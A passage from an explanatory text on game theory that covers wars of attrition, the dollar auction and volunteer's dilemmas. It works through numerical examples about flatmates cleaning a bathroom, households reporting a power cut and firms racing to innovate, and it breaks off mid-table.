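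Abreu and Gul (2000) used this idea in *Bargaining and Reputation* to explain how two people divide a sum of money when their demands add up to more than the total. A small fraction of people are stubborn and will never accept less than they first demanded. Everyone else can pretend to be stubborn, so the negotiation becomes a war of attrition over who concedes first, with a single equilibrium. A player is stronger if she is more likely to be stubborn or if her opponent is more impatient, and weaker if she demands more. A greedy demand leaves her opponent little to gain by conceding, so he has little reason to hurry. To keep him indifferent between conceding and waiting, she must concede at a low rate, so she takes longer to convince him that she is stubborn.

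As stubborn people become very rare, the delay disappears. If there are enough different kinds of stubborn people on both sides, the shares then depend only on the players' patience. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year would get two-thirds of the money against someone who discounts it at 10 percent.

Myatt studied a game in which fighting can go on forever and each player knows only her own value for the prize, so a player may seem weak without being weak. He tried three small changes to the standard game. In the first, a player who tries to quit may fail and have to fight forever. In the second, the winner also loses something for the time she had planned to stay, even if the loser left earlier. In the third, chance decides who gets the prize if both players are still fighting at a distant deadline. All three penalize planning to stay indefinitely, and each leaves a single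 equilibrium.

As the change approaches zero, the player others see as weaker almost always quits at once. Perceived strength here depends on the highest values others think a player might have, because only a player with a very high value could carry out a threat to fight for a very long time. When values are normally distributed, a player with a lower average value can count as stronger if her value is more uncertain. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, likewise finds that uncertainty about a player tends to strengthen her.

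The prize may therefore go to the player who values it less. In one of Myatt's examples, the players' values follow exponential distributions with means of 1 and 2/3. The second player has the higher value two times in five, but she quits immediately in the limit, which is an extreme case. With a deadline at ten times the first player's average value, a second player with a typical value still wins 15 percent of the time and has a 37 percent chance of having the higher value. Myatt advises anyone who applies the model to account for the size of the disturbance, and to expect the weaker side to leave quickly rather than instantly.

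Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object that assuming stubborn players abandons the study of rational choice, which is the purpose of game theory. The objection has less force where a player has a good reason never to quit. Myatt mentions a model by Fudenberg and Tirole in which a firm may be profitable even with its competitor still in the market, so it loses nothing by staying. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also argue that the method selects one equilibrium only if the players' values have an upper limit. This is hard to reconcile with Myatt's result, which covers distributions without such a limit, and they credit him with uniqueness for general distributions. Myatt's argument seems more convincing. If the opponent might never quit, staying forever is ruinous however much the prize is worth, so the ordinary players on both sides must all have quit by the same moment, and only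 one equilibrium meets that requirement.

If one side surrenders immediately, the model doesn't explain why long fights happen. Myatt suggests that a player who looks weak may fight for a while, hoping this will change people's opinion of her. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, explains delay without hidden values by letting the costs of fighting change randomly while both sides observe them. In the only equilibrium, both sides fight until conditions become bad enough for one of them, which then surrenders.

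### The dollar auction

In the war of attrition, costs grow as time passes. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a contest in which the players take turns raising the cost themselves. An auctioneer offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay his last bid and gets nothing. Shubik and his colleagues played the game at parties, and he recommended waiting until "spirits are high".

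If bids go up in nickels, the first few look like bargains, at 10 or 15 cents for a dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes the point where one player has offered 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first player loses 95 cents if he stops, but only 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins. The other player would then stand to lose a dollar, so he has the same reason to go on. The incentive is the same at higher prices. A player who has bid $9.95 against $10 can still spend another 10 cents for a chance at a dollar, because the $9.95 is a sunk cost.

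The dollar auction has a mixed equilibrium like that of the war of attrition. The player who is behind must add 10 cents to his last bid to retake the lead, and he wins the dollar if the other player then quits. He is indifferent between bidding and quitting if the other player quits with probability 0.10. This probability is the cost of one more round divided by the value of the prize, like the exit rate c/V in the war of attrition, and it stays the same however high the bidding has gone.

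Shubik conjectured that the auctioneer could expect to take in more than a dollar. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) showed that this can't happen in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Bidding in a single auction may well pass a dollar, but anyone can guarantee herself zero by never bidding, so the bidders cannot lose money on average. When only two of them compete, the bidding can still use up everything they stood to gain. Ødegaard and Zheng also found better equilibria for the bidders, in which the lowest of three active bidders repeatedly outbids the two leaders and all three keep part of the gain.

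### Why limited budgets stop the bidding

If the players can go on raising forever, they have no last bid from which to reason backward. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, gave two bidders limited budgets, which both know. They bid in nickels and can't make deals or threats. A player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding doesn't bid. If each has $2.50, in the solution the first player opens at 60 cents and the second stays out.

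The reasoning works backward from the highest possible bid, $2.50, which nobody can beat. If a player has bid $1.55 and the other outbids him with less than $2.50, he will jump to $2.50, because that costs him only another 95 cents and is certain to win the dollar. His opponent can therefore beat a bid of $1.55 only by going straight to $2.50. If her own last bid was $1.50 or less, that would cost her at least another dollar, so she gives up.

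A bid of $1.55 is thus effectively final against such an opponent, and the same argument applies to a bid of 60 cents. A player who has bid 60 cents and been overtaken will jump to $1.55, since he is paying another 95 cents for a dollar. The other player would therefore have to bid $1.55 immediately to beat him, and a player who has bid nothing won't pay $1.55 for a dollar. So the first player opens at 60 cents, the second doesn't bid, and the first makes 40 cents. If he opened lower, the second player could bid 60 cents herself and win.

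There is no escalation because both players can see what it would lead to. The opening bid deters a challenge because the opener can't get his 60 cents back. If he were challenged, raising to $1.55 would leave him 5 cents better off than quitting, so his threat to raise is credible. At the party, the same disregard for sunk costs keeps the bidding going. O'Neill's players work this out before the first bid, whereas Shubik's guests, by his account, did not start calculating until at least two people had bid.

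*More Escalation* (2008), a textbook chapter, proves the general theorem. The safe bids lie 95 cents apart, counting down from the budget, and the first player opens with the lowest of them. A small change in the budget can therefore greatly change the opening bid. If each player has $2.85, the safe bids are $2.85, $1.90 and 95 cents, so the first player opens at 95 cents and makes only a nickel. If each has $2.90, the lowest safe bid is 5 cents, and he can win the dollar for that amount. A bidder who misjudges the budgets by a nickel may open far too low, which gives the second player a reason to bid.

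## Waiting for someone else to volunteer

In the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, people choose without knowing what the others will do, but often they can wait and see. Suppose Ann and Bob share a flat with a filthy bathroom. Cleaning it would cost either of them K = 60, and every day it stays dirty costs each of them w = 2. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, treat this kind of waiting as a war of attrition in which giving in means doing the job. The prize is avoiding the cleaning, which is worth K, and the flow cost is w.

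For two people, this is the same game as Carl and Dora's contest for the car. In larger groups, a contest for a car goes on until only one person remains, whereas the flatmates stop waiting as soon as one of them gives in. That person loses, and the other N − 1 win.

### How long the job stays undone

Suppose N flatmates all have the same costs, and each gives in at the same rate, λ per day. If Ann waits for a short extra time, dt, it costs her w × dt. The chance that one of the other N − 1 cleans the bathroom in that time is (N − 1) × λ × dt, and if so, she saves K. She is indifferent when

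w × dt = (N − 1) × λ × K × dt, so λ = w/((N − 1)K)

The wait ends when any of the N gives in, which happens at the rate Nλ. The average delay is therefore

1/(Nλ) = (N − 1)K/(Nw)

With K = 60 and w = 2, the formulas give these averages:

| Flatmates | Delay | Each one's loss from waiting | Each one's loss from cleaning | Total loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 days | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 24 days | 48 | 12 | 60 |
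| 10 | 27 days | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Larger groups wait longer for the same reason they fail more often in the one-shot game. To keep Ann indifferent, her flatmates as a group must give in at the rate w/K, or on average once every 30 days, however many of them there are. Ann's own rate adds to this but shrinks as the group grows, so the average delay rises toward 30 days without reaching it. Individual waits vary a lot. A group of ten waits more than 30 days about a third of the time, and by then each member has lost more from the dirt than they would have lost by cleaning.

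Each person's expected loss is always K. Ann is indifferent between cleaning and waiting at every moment, so her plan must be worth the same to her as cleaning the bathroom on the first day. Together the ten flatmates expect to lose 600, although one of them could do the job at a loss of 60. The payoff is U − K, just as in the one-shot game, so they gain nothing from being able to watch each other. Exactly one person eventually does the job, and the waste comes from the delay, whereas in the one-shot game the job may stay undone forever or several people may do it at once.

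Shapira and Eshel (2000), in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, found the same pattern when the stakes are life and death. They borrow an example from Richard Dawkins, in which penguins hesitate at the edge of the water because a seal may be waiting. Suppose the first of N penguins to dive dies with probability D, and until one dives, the group faces a constant risk, m per minute, of a catastrophe that kills them all. Each penguin then dives at the rate m(1 − D)/((N − 1)D). This is the flatmates' formula with D as the cost of volunteering and m(1 − D) as the cost of waiting, since a penguin that waits runs the risk m of losing the 1 − D chance of survival it would have had by diving.

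If D is 0.2 and m is 1 percent, each penguin survives with probability 0.8 in a group of any size, but the catastrophe comes before anyone dives 11 percent of the time in a pair and 18 percent of the time in a group of ten. Shapira and Eshel also modeled penguins dying one at a time, and found that a penguin's chances of survival still don't depend on how many companions it has left. If diving is quickly becoming safer, no penguin dives until the danger falls more slowly.

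Identical flatmates also have equilibria without delay, in which one of them cleans on the first day and the others never would. If two flatmates have different costs, the mixed equilibrium has the same odd feature as in the earlier games, in that the one with the higher cost is more likely to clean. When cleaning costs Ann 40 and Bob 60, Bob does it 60 percent of the time.

### When nobody knows the others' costs

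In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) model a job that benefits everyone equally, where each person knows only her own cost of doing it. In the equilibrium they found, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg describe delay as the coordination device in this model. The delay is wasteful, but it ensures that only one person does the job and that she is the one with the lowest cost.

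The plan follows from the same kind of condition as in the war of attrition with private values, except that any of the N − 1 others may now give in first. Let T(k) be the day on which a person with cost k gives in, and h the hazard rate of the cost distribution. With a waiting cost of w per day, she is indifferent when

w × T′(k) = (N − 1) × k × h(k)

Averaged over all possible costs, the expected delay is (N − 1)/(Nw) times the expected lowest cost in the group. This is the earlier formula with the expected lowest cost in place of K, a substitution that can change how group size affects the delay. In each row of the next table, the average cost is 60 and all costs in the stated range are equally likely.

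| Cost of cleaning | Delay with 2 flatmates | With 10 | With a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 15 days | 27 days | 30 days |
| Between 30 and 90 | 12.5 days | 16 days | 15 days |
| Between 0 and 120 | 10 days | 4.9 days | 0 days |

Any given person waits longer in a larger group. In the last row, someone with a cost of 60 would hold out for 12 days against one flatmate and for 104 days against nine. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who hardly minds the job and volunteers first, which tends to shorten the wait.

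In a very large group, each person's loss from waiting approaches the lowest cost anyone could have. Bliss and Nalebuff derived a corresponding limit for people who discount the future. Their result that a very large group wastes nothing holds only if the lowest possible cost is zero, as Li (2023) points out in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*. If the lowest possible cost is 30, a large group almost certainly includes people whose cost is close to 30, but each of them still has a reason to let someone else volunteer.

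Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, compared four versions of the game, which differ in whether players can see each other's behaviour and whether they know each other's costs and benefits. When players are uncertain enough about each other's costs and benefits, a larger group may be more likely to produce a volunteer. An individual may also volunteer more often when she knows less about the others.

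Bilodeau and Slivinski object that Bliss and Nalebuff did not settle who volunteers, because a game that could go on forever has infinitely many equilibria. Li's later result partly answers this objection. In his model, each person's cost is public and their benefit is private, and anyone might value the job at less than it costs them, in which case they never volunteer. Li proves that this possibility leaves essentially one equilibrium, for any number of players.

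The proof relies on an instability that only one path of behaviour avoids. As time passes, anyone still waiting looks more and more likely to be someone who will never do the job. If Bob gives in a little more slowly than in equilibrium, the others would have to give in faster to keep him willing to wait. But they would be willing to give in only if Bob did not speed up, since otherwise they would rather wait for him. He would therefore fall further and further behind.

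Li also allows people to differ in what others believe about them. Suppose the job costs 1, and Bob knows that Ann's benefit could be anything from 0 to 3, while Ann knows that his is at most 2. Ann volunteers immediately if her benefit is above 2, which happens a third of the time, but Bob never volunteers immediately. With three or more players, some may not consider volunteering until the others have held out for a while. If others expect a person to value the job highly, she volunteers sooner than someone else with the same benefit, because the others wait for her.

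Li applies this to the Golden Triangle, a drug-trafficking region on the borders of Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. After attackers killed 13 crew members on two Chinese cargo ships in October 2011, China took the lead in policing the Mekong River. Li suggests that the attack may have led China to value security there more than any other country did, which in the model can make China act at once. The case is consistent with the model, but nobody measured those values, and a government may respond to the killing of its citizens for reasons that have little to do with waiting for its neighbours to act.

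### The last day worth volunteering

According to Moroz and colleagues, Weesie solved a version of this game in 1993 in which all players know each other's costs. If the benefit falls over time and costs differ, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the person with the lowest cost to volunteer at once. Moroz and colleagues use similar reasoning about the victim of a theft. Bilodeau and Slivinski obtained a similar result by giving each player a finite horizon.

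Suppose Ann, Bob and Emma share a flat until their lease ends on day 100, and one thorough cleaning will last until then. Each loses 2 for every day of dirt. Ann would lose 40 by cleaning, Bob 60 and Emma 80. If Ann cleans on day 80, she avoids 20 days of dirt, which exactly offsets the 40 she loses by cleaning. After day 80, she would lose more by cleaning than by living with the dirt, so she would never clean. In general, without discounting, a player who loses K by volunteering and w for each day that nobody has volunteered has a last date for volunteering K/w days before her horizon. Bob's is day 70 and Emma's is day 60.

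Backward induction starts from these dates. If the bathroom is still dirty just after day 70, Ann knows that neither Bob nor Emma will ever clean it. She still gains by cleaning it herself, and each further day of waiting lowers her payoff by 2, so she cleans it immediately.

On day 69, Bob can therefore expect Ann to clean very soon. Waiting for her costs him about 2, and cleaning costs him 60. He would rather wait for her at any time after day 40, because up to 30 days of dirt cost him less than the cleaning. Emma, whose cost is higher, would wait even longer.

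Ann can work this out too. If they get as far as day 40, she knows that nobody else will clean before day 70. Waiting would only mean 30 more days of dirt before she did the job anyway, so she cleans on day 40. This gives Bob a reason to wait from day 10, which in turn gives Ann a reason to clean on day 10. One more step of the same reasoning leads Ann to clean the bathroom on the first day. She loses 40, and the others lose nothing.

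The player with the latest last date volunteers, even if another player has a lower cost. If Ann were moving out on day 60, her last date would be day 40. Bob's would then be later, so he would clean at once, although the job costs him more. Bilodeau and Slivinski draw the same conclusion about university departments, where professors close to retirement have less reason to become chair than younger colleagues.

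They also conclude that, other things equal, the most impatient player volunteers. This is doubtful. With a discount rate r, their formula puts the last date at

horizon − (1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1))

where B is the benefit-cost ratio. A higher r makes the date later if B stays the same, but B itself contains r, since it is the daily benefit divided by r times the cost. If two flatmates have the same daily benefit and the same cost, the more impatient one has the earlier date, because she cares less about the clean days to come. Discounting at 1 percent a day would move Ann's last date from day 80 to about day 78. In Li's model, impatient people do volunteer sooner, but there the benefit arrives all at once and impatience is the only thing that makes waiting costly.

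People may also care who does the job. A professor might dread one colleague's plans as chair and like another's. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that such preferences don't affect who volunteers, as long as each person would rather have any colleague do the job than do it herself. The last date on which a player would volunteer depends only on how she compares doing the job herself with nobody doing it. If she would take the job to keep a particular colleague out, the game is no longer a war of attrition.

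### What the argument needs

The conclusion that one person volunteers immediately depends on a finite horizon, a fixed cost of volunteering, common knowledge of everyone's costs and benefits, and no tie for the latest date.

Without a finite horizon, nobody has a last date. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that any player, even Emma, may then be the one who volunteers at once in equilibrium. Allowing for small mistakes doesn't remove these equilibria. If Emma cleaned with only 99 percent probability at each chance, the others would still be happy to wait for her.

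They argue that the finite-horizon outcome still stands out because the infinite game is the limit of games with longer and longer horizons, each of which has the same kind of solution. They also note that careers and lives end, but expecting an end is not enough. The players have to know roughly when it will come. If the landlord might end the lease on any day, with the same small probability each day, cleaning would be worth as much on day 200 as on day 1. With no last date, all the equilibria would return.

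The fixed cost matters because it makes volunteering unprofitable near the end. If keeping the bathroom clean took a little effort every day but nothing to start, anyone who found it worthwhile on the first day would still find it worthwhile on the last, so nobody could count on the others becoming unwilling to volunteer. Bilodeau and Slivinski argue that any fixed cost, however small, is enough.

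Common knowledge is a more demanding assumption. If cleaning costs Ann 40 and Bob 41, their last dates are half a day apart, and Ann cleans on the first day because of what would happen in that half-day, eleven weeks later. If either were unsure whose cost was lower, the argument could not begin, and their situation would be closer to the one Bliss and Nalebuff describe.

With an exact tie, neither player can count on the other to drop out first. If cleaning costs Ann and Bob 40 each, they can randomise as in the infinite game, with an average delay of about ten days. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, likewise found both symmetric and asymmetric subgame perfect equilibria for identical players. In theory, then, a difference of 1 in Bob's cost, which the two might never notice, removes the whole delay. That seems unlikely in a real flat, and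 participants in *Volunteering a Public Service*, a laboratory test, did not treat the subgame perfect strategies as the obvious way to play.

Larger differences between people may make it easier to settle who volunteers. Shi (2026), in *Essays in Applied Game Theory*, studied two procrastinators. If they procrastinate to a similar degree, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise and the job gets done late. If one is much worse than the other, only the milder procrastinator volunteers in the only stationary equilibrium, possibly sooner than anyone would if neither person procrastinated.

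### Drawing lots at the deadline

A deadline has a different effect if somebody has to do the job when the deadline arrives. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) models two people who can wait for each other until a fixed date, when a random draw selects one of them. Suppose cleaning costs 60 to whichever of Ann and Bob does it, and the landlord will draw lots to choose one. Waiting for the draw costs each of them 2 a day, plus an expected 30 from the even chance of being chosen. If the draw is less than 15 days away, this total is below the 60 it costs to clean now, so both wait. With a draw on day 5, each expects to lose 40.

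A draw more than 15 days away doesn't help the players in the symmetric equilibrium. Each still expects to lose 60, the same as with no deadline. They volunteer at random at the usual rate until 15 days before the draw, then stop volunteering because they would rather wait for it.

A draw can also make it useful not to know one's own cost. Suppose cleaning will cost each of them either 20 or 100, with equal probability, and the draw is on day 12. If neither learns their own cost, both wait and expect to lose 54. Now suppose Ann learns hers, and Bob knows that she has but not what she found. If her cost is 20, she does best to clean at once, and if it is 100, she waits for the draw. On average, she loses 47 and Bob loses 27.

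Bob would lose about 30 if he also found out his cost, so he is better off not asking, even though the information is free. As long as he doesn't know, Ann can be sure he will wait for the draw, so she cleans if the job turns out to be easy for her. Morath is thinking of staff meetings, where an employee who asks how much work a task involves may be more likely to end up with it. When the deadline is far enough away, both people prefer to know.

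## When the benefit is not free to the party that does not pay

Someone who lets another person act often loses something too. They may bear part of the damage or share the bill, and may even lose what the other person gains. In the examples so far, a household that left the phone call to a neighbour, or a flatmate who left the cleaning to somebody else, got the whole benefit and lost nothing.

The kind of game depends on what a player gets by paying, what she gets if another player pays, and what she gets if nobody pays. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* calls these the return to leading, the return to following and the terminal return. A player who pays gets U − K, as before. If someone else pays instead, she now gets U − s, where s is the charge she still bears. If nobody pays, everyone gets 0.

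| Condition | Order of the payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|
| s < K < U | Letting another pay is best, nobody paying is worst | Volunteer's dilemma |
| s = K < U | Paying and letting another pay are equally good | No conflict over who pays |
| K < s and K < U | Paying is best | Race to act first |
| s < U < K | Letting another pay is best, paying is worst | Nobody pays |

The standard volunteer's dilemma is the top row with s = 0. A job can also move down the table if K falls. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that a department chair comes with a larger office, more pay and less teaching. If these perks outweigh the trouble, K is negative and people compete for the post.

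### Racing to act first

A race does no harm if all players can act at the same time. If s were above K, each household would phone whatever the others did and get U − K, its highest possible payoff. Races become wasteful when only one player can be first and acting early costs more.

Suppose only Ann or Bob can do a certain repair, which is worth 10 to each of them. Whoever doesn't do it is charged 5 and so gets 5. The repair would cost 8 today, and the cost falls by 1 a day until it reaches 2 on day 6. Whoever did it on day 6 would get 8. But the other, who would get only 5, would rather do it just before then, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier moment back to day 3, when the repair costs 5 and doing it is no better than leaving it to the other. One of them therefore pays on day 3. Each gets 5, and the race to go first wastes 3, because the repair would have cost only 2 on day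 6.

*Quick or Persistent?* (2015) finds the same levelling of payoffs in a model of two firms that choose when to switch to a new investment. If leading is worth more than following, both may switch at the same moment, and this risk lowers their expected payoffs to the follower's. If leading and following are worth the same, each firm has an even chance of leading.

The charge closely resembles the cost of copying a product. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, modelled two identical firms that can each enter a growing market as innovator or imitator. If imitation is cheap, each firm waits for the other to innovate, but if it is expensive, they race to innovate first. Without patent protection, ordinary drugs are easy to copy, whereas a company copying a vaccine has to work out the production process and run its own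 clinical trials.

The two firms together do best when the cost of imitation is at the point where a war of attrition becomes a race. In a war of attrition, each firm's expected value equals the innovator's, which rises with the cost of imitation because more expensive imitation comes later and leaves the innovator alone in the market for longer. In a race, each firm's expected value equals the imitator's, which falls as imitation gets more expensive. The cost that is best for the firms may not be best for their customers, who gain from both earlier innovation and quicker imitation.

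The table compares payoffs at a single moment, which can mislead when payoffs change over time. *Preemption with a second-mover advantage* (Smirnov and Wait, 2021) shows that players may rush to act first even if following is better than leading at every date. Suppose Ann would get 5 by leading on Monday and 6 by following, but 3 by leading on Tuesday and 4 by following. If she expects Bob to act on Tuesday, she does better to lead on Monday and get 5 than to wait and get 4.

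The outcome also depends on whether waiting reduces a party's payoff. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Stańczak and Struski (2026) consider two shops with stock that they bought before the wholesale price rose. Both still earn a margin at the old retail price. If one raises its price, the other gains customers but may run out of stock and disappoint them. Waiting is therefore profitable, and only the penalty on the last shop to move limits the delay. In the symmetric equilibrium, the shops choose their dates at random, because a shop that knew it would move first would gain by waiting a little longer, while two shops with the same date would each gain by moving slightly earlier. This result requires the shops to commit to their dates in advance. A shop that could change its plan after its rival had moved might keep the old price, since it could no longer avoid the penalty.

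### A charge on the non-payer

In the power cut example, the company might first reconnect the households that phoned. The others would get their electricity an hour later, and the extra hour would cost each of them s, which is less than K. The results below about this cost are derived from the standard model, not from experiments.

Phoning still gives Ann U − K for certain. If she refrains, she gets U − s provided that at least one of the others phones. Each of the others refrains with probability q, so she is indifferent when

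U − K = (U − s) × (1 − q^(N−1))

which gives

q^(N−1) = (K − s)/(U − s)

When s = 0, this is the earlier formula. The probability that nobody phones is again q^N. The next table uses U = 10 and K = 2.

| Charge | Each of 5 phones | Nobody phones, 2 households | 5 households | 10 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.134 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
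| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a household that leaves the call to somebody else is charged half the cost of phoning, the chance that nobody phones on a street of five households falls from about 0.13 to 0.06. If the charge equals the full cost, a household gains nothing by leaving the call to somebody else, so it may as well phone. At any smaller charge, larger groups are still more likely to end up with nobody phoning.

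The charge leaves the households no better off. Each still expects U − K, or 8, since it can always get that by phoning. The benefit of greater reliability exactly offsets the charge and the extra calls. If the households had already agreed on a single caller, the charge would only make the other four worse off by 1 each. If the charge is a fee that somebody receives, the recipient's revenue adds to the total payoff. Five households facing a fee of 1 pay about 2.6 in total on average. The average revenue is highest, at about 3.6, with a fee of roughly 1.65. A higher fee brings in less because more households phone to avoid it.

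The charge works only because phoning avoids it. If a surge on reconnection damaged equipment worth 1 in every house, including the callers', the benefit would fall to 9 for everyone, and the chance that nobody phones on a street of five would rise to 0.15.

In the waiting version, a flatmate who lets someone else clean the bathroom saves K − s instead of K. The average delay is therefore

(N − 1)(K − s)/(Nw)

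With five flatmates, a cleaning cost of 60 and a waiting cost of 2 a day each, charging 30 to every flatmate who doesn't clean cuts the expected delay from 24 days to 12. Each flatmate still expects to lose 60: 24 from the dirt, 12 from cleaning and 24 from the charge.

These results assume that everyone faces the same charge. *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Wang, 2022) gives the exit rates when players differ. Each player has a ratio of flow cost to prize value, and her exit rate is the sum of all players' ratios divided by N − 1, minus her own ratio. If only Bob among three flatmates faces a charge of 30, the formula gives him an exit rate of zero, so he never cleans, although the charge was meant to make him do so. The other two give in twice as fast as before. This is the swimmer's paradox again, and it is no more convincing as a prediction here. If each of two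 flatmates had the same tiny chance of being someone who never gives in, the one who faced the charge would almost always clean at once.

### Volunteers who share the cost

The cost to each volunteer may also depend on how many people volunteer. In *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998), the volunteers divide K equally, as people do when they paint a community centre together. A household that phones alone pays 2, two that phone pay 1 each, and those that don't phone pay nothing.

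If each of the others phones with probability p = 1 − q, Ann can expect to pay K(1 − q^N)/(Np) by phoning. By refraining, she risks losing U with probability q^(N−1). She is indifferent when

U × q^(N−1) = K(1 − q^N)/(Np)

Weesie and Franzen proved that this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. It has no simple formula for larger groups, but with U = 10 and K = 2 it gives these results:

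| Households | Nobody phones, full cost each | Nobody phones, cost shared | Each one's expected payoff, cost shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 9.2 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 0.07 | 9.3 |

Sharing the cost does not solve the problem in a large group, because too few people volunteer to make each share small. The average number of volunteers approaches 2.7 in this example, so a volunteer can still expect to bear a substantial part of the cost. Weesie and Franzen proved that each person's probability of volunteering and the chance of success both fall as the group grows. They also found that sharing can at most double the chance of success, and comes close to doing so only when the cost is nearly as large as the benefit.

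Expected payoffs nevertheless rise with group size. Because the households that phone share the cost, extra calls waste nothing: the total is 2 however many households phone. The households lose out only when nobody phones.

Two players behave the same way whether they share the cost or the non-payer is charged K/2. In both games, Ann loses 1 by phoning if Bob also phones, and gains 8 by phoning if he doesn't. The households therefore phone equally often in both games, but each expects 8.9 when they share the cost and only 8 when they face the charge. Volunteers could also draw lots for the whole bill instead of dividing it. This makes no difference to people who care only about their average payoff, but people who dislike risk volunteer more readily if they divide the bill.

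Weesie and Franzen tested the model with a mailed questionnaire, which 465 students in Berne completed correctly. The benefit was 100 points and the cost 40 or 80, in groups of two, four or eight. Sharing the cost encouraged volunteering. At the higher cost, 21 percent of students in pairs volunteered when each volunteer paid in full and 53 percent when volunteers shared, compared with predictions of 20 and 33 percent. But students in groups of eight volunteered far more often than the model predicts. From the individual choices, Weesie and Franzen calculated that at the higher cost without sharing, a pair would have at least one volunteer 38 percent of the time and a group of eight 73 percent. The model predicts that this chance falls with group size, from 36 percent for a pair to 22 percent for a group of eight. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit, but the numerical predictions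 were still inaccurate.

Amir and colleagues reversed the effect of group size with a cost-synergy model in which each of k volunteers bears a cost of U × (K/U)^k, so extra volunteers reduce the total cost. With U = 10 and K = 2, a lone volunteer bears a cost of 2, two bear 0.4 each and three bear 0.08 each. Potential whistle-blowers may face costs of this kind, since an employer who can easily punish one of them may be unable to punish ten.

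Each individual is still less likely to volunteer as the group grows. Larger groups always succeed more often if K/U is low enough, and always less often if it is high enough. In between, the chance of success first falls and then rises with group size. This happens in the example, where the failure rate is 2.3 per thousand in a pair, 2.7 in a group of three and 1.1 in a group of ten. If K were 8, the failure rates for the same group sizes would be 58, 66 and 73 percent.

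A single volunteer is then not always the best outcome. With K = 2, two players who randomise have a combined expected payoff of 19.0, compared with 18 if only one volunteers. In the standard game, randomising always does worse than having one volunteer. The reversal depends on a steep fall in costs. If volunteers split a fixed total cost, Weesie and Franzen's result still holds.

Amir and colleagues returned to equal sharing in their 2026 paper on repeated play. In a single round, every pure equilibrium has exactly one volunteer, although any larger number would be just as efficient. When the game repeats, players who care enough about the future can sustain any number of volunteers by threatening to stop cooperating for good if one drops out. A lone volunteer needs no such threat, since nobody else will do the job if she stops. Two is the hardest number to sustain, partly because either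 volunteer can drop out and save half the cost while the job still gets done, whereas one of ten would save only a tenth. Cooperation is also easier to sustain in larger groups of players. Amir and colleagues conclude that it is best for everyone to volunteer, because that is also the fairest arrangement.

### Paying after giving up

In the contest for the car, a player who quits stops bearing the flow cost. In some contests, a player who quits still bears some or all of it. Levin describes a faculty meeting that can't end until five people have agreed to join a committee. Those who agree early may have to keep paying attention like everyone else, may be able to do other work while they wait, or may be free to leave. Let a be the share of the flow cost that people still bear after they give up. It is 1 if volunteers must keep paying attention and 0 if they can leave.

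Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, solved this game for any number of players and prizes, when each player knows only the value of the prize to herself. The share a has no effect if one more exit will end the contest, as with the flatmates, so it matters only if at least two people have to give up. Let M be the number of prizes and j the number of players who still have to quit. With a flow cost of 1 and the hazard rate h(v) as before, the time it takes to get from players with value v to those with slightly higher values is given by

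T′(v) = a^(j−1) × M × v × h(v)

When j = 1, this is the familiar condition for the last round. The condition for earlier rounds comes from the choice facing a player who is about to quit when at least one other must still quit after her. She has almost no chance of winning in the next few moments, so she cares only about her total cost until the contest ends. She pays the full flow cost if she stays while the contest moves past players with slightly higher values than hers, but only the share a of it if she quits and the next round begins. For her to be indifferent, the next round must take 1/a times as long to cover the same range of values.

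At a = 1, all rounds therefore run at the same speed. Each player chooses a quitting time at the start and keeps to it, regardless of how many rivals remain or when they leave. Because she has to pay until the contest ends even if she quits, she would leave earlier if that shortened the contest. Klemperer and Bulow apply this case to companies choosing a common technical standard. Each company suffers losses until they agree on one, even after it has given up on its own proposal. Farrell and Simcoe also treat standards committees as a war of attrition, in which firms with a stake in one technology hold out until a side concedes.

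As a approaches 0, the early rounds take almost no time, leaving one more player than there are prizes. Those players fight the last round at the usual pace. The players who leave in the early rounds are always those with the lowest values, although nobody can see anyone else's value. An example is a market with too many firms, where a firm stops losing money once it leaves. The result describes a limit, because at exactly a = 0 the game has no symmetric equilibrium of this kind.

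Levin works through a case with three players, one prize and a = 1/2. Suppose Frank joins Carl and Dora at the car, and whoever lets go must wait for a lift home, which costs half as much per hour as standing. Each values the car at anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and standing costs 1 an hour. The first person lets go after 25 minutes on average, by which time the three have spent 1.25 between them. The other two then stand for another 2.5 hours on average and spend 5 between them, while the one who let go spends 1.25 waiting, which brings the total to 7.5.

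That is also what the car is worth to the average winner, so the three of them together gain nothing. People with high values still expect to gain, but at the expense of those with low ones. Someone who doesn't want the car at all lets go immediately and still expects to lose 0.83 waiting for the others. The same calculation for other values of a gives these averages:

| Share paid after quitting | First exit | Whole contest | Total cost | Total gain |
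|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | At once | 2.5 hours | 5 | 2.5 |
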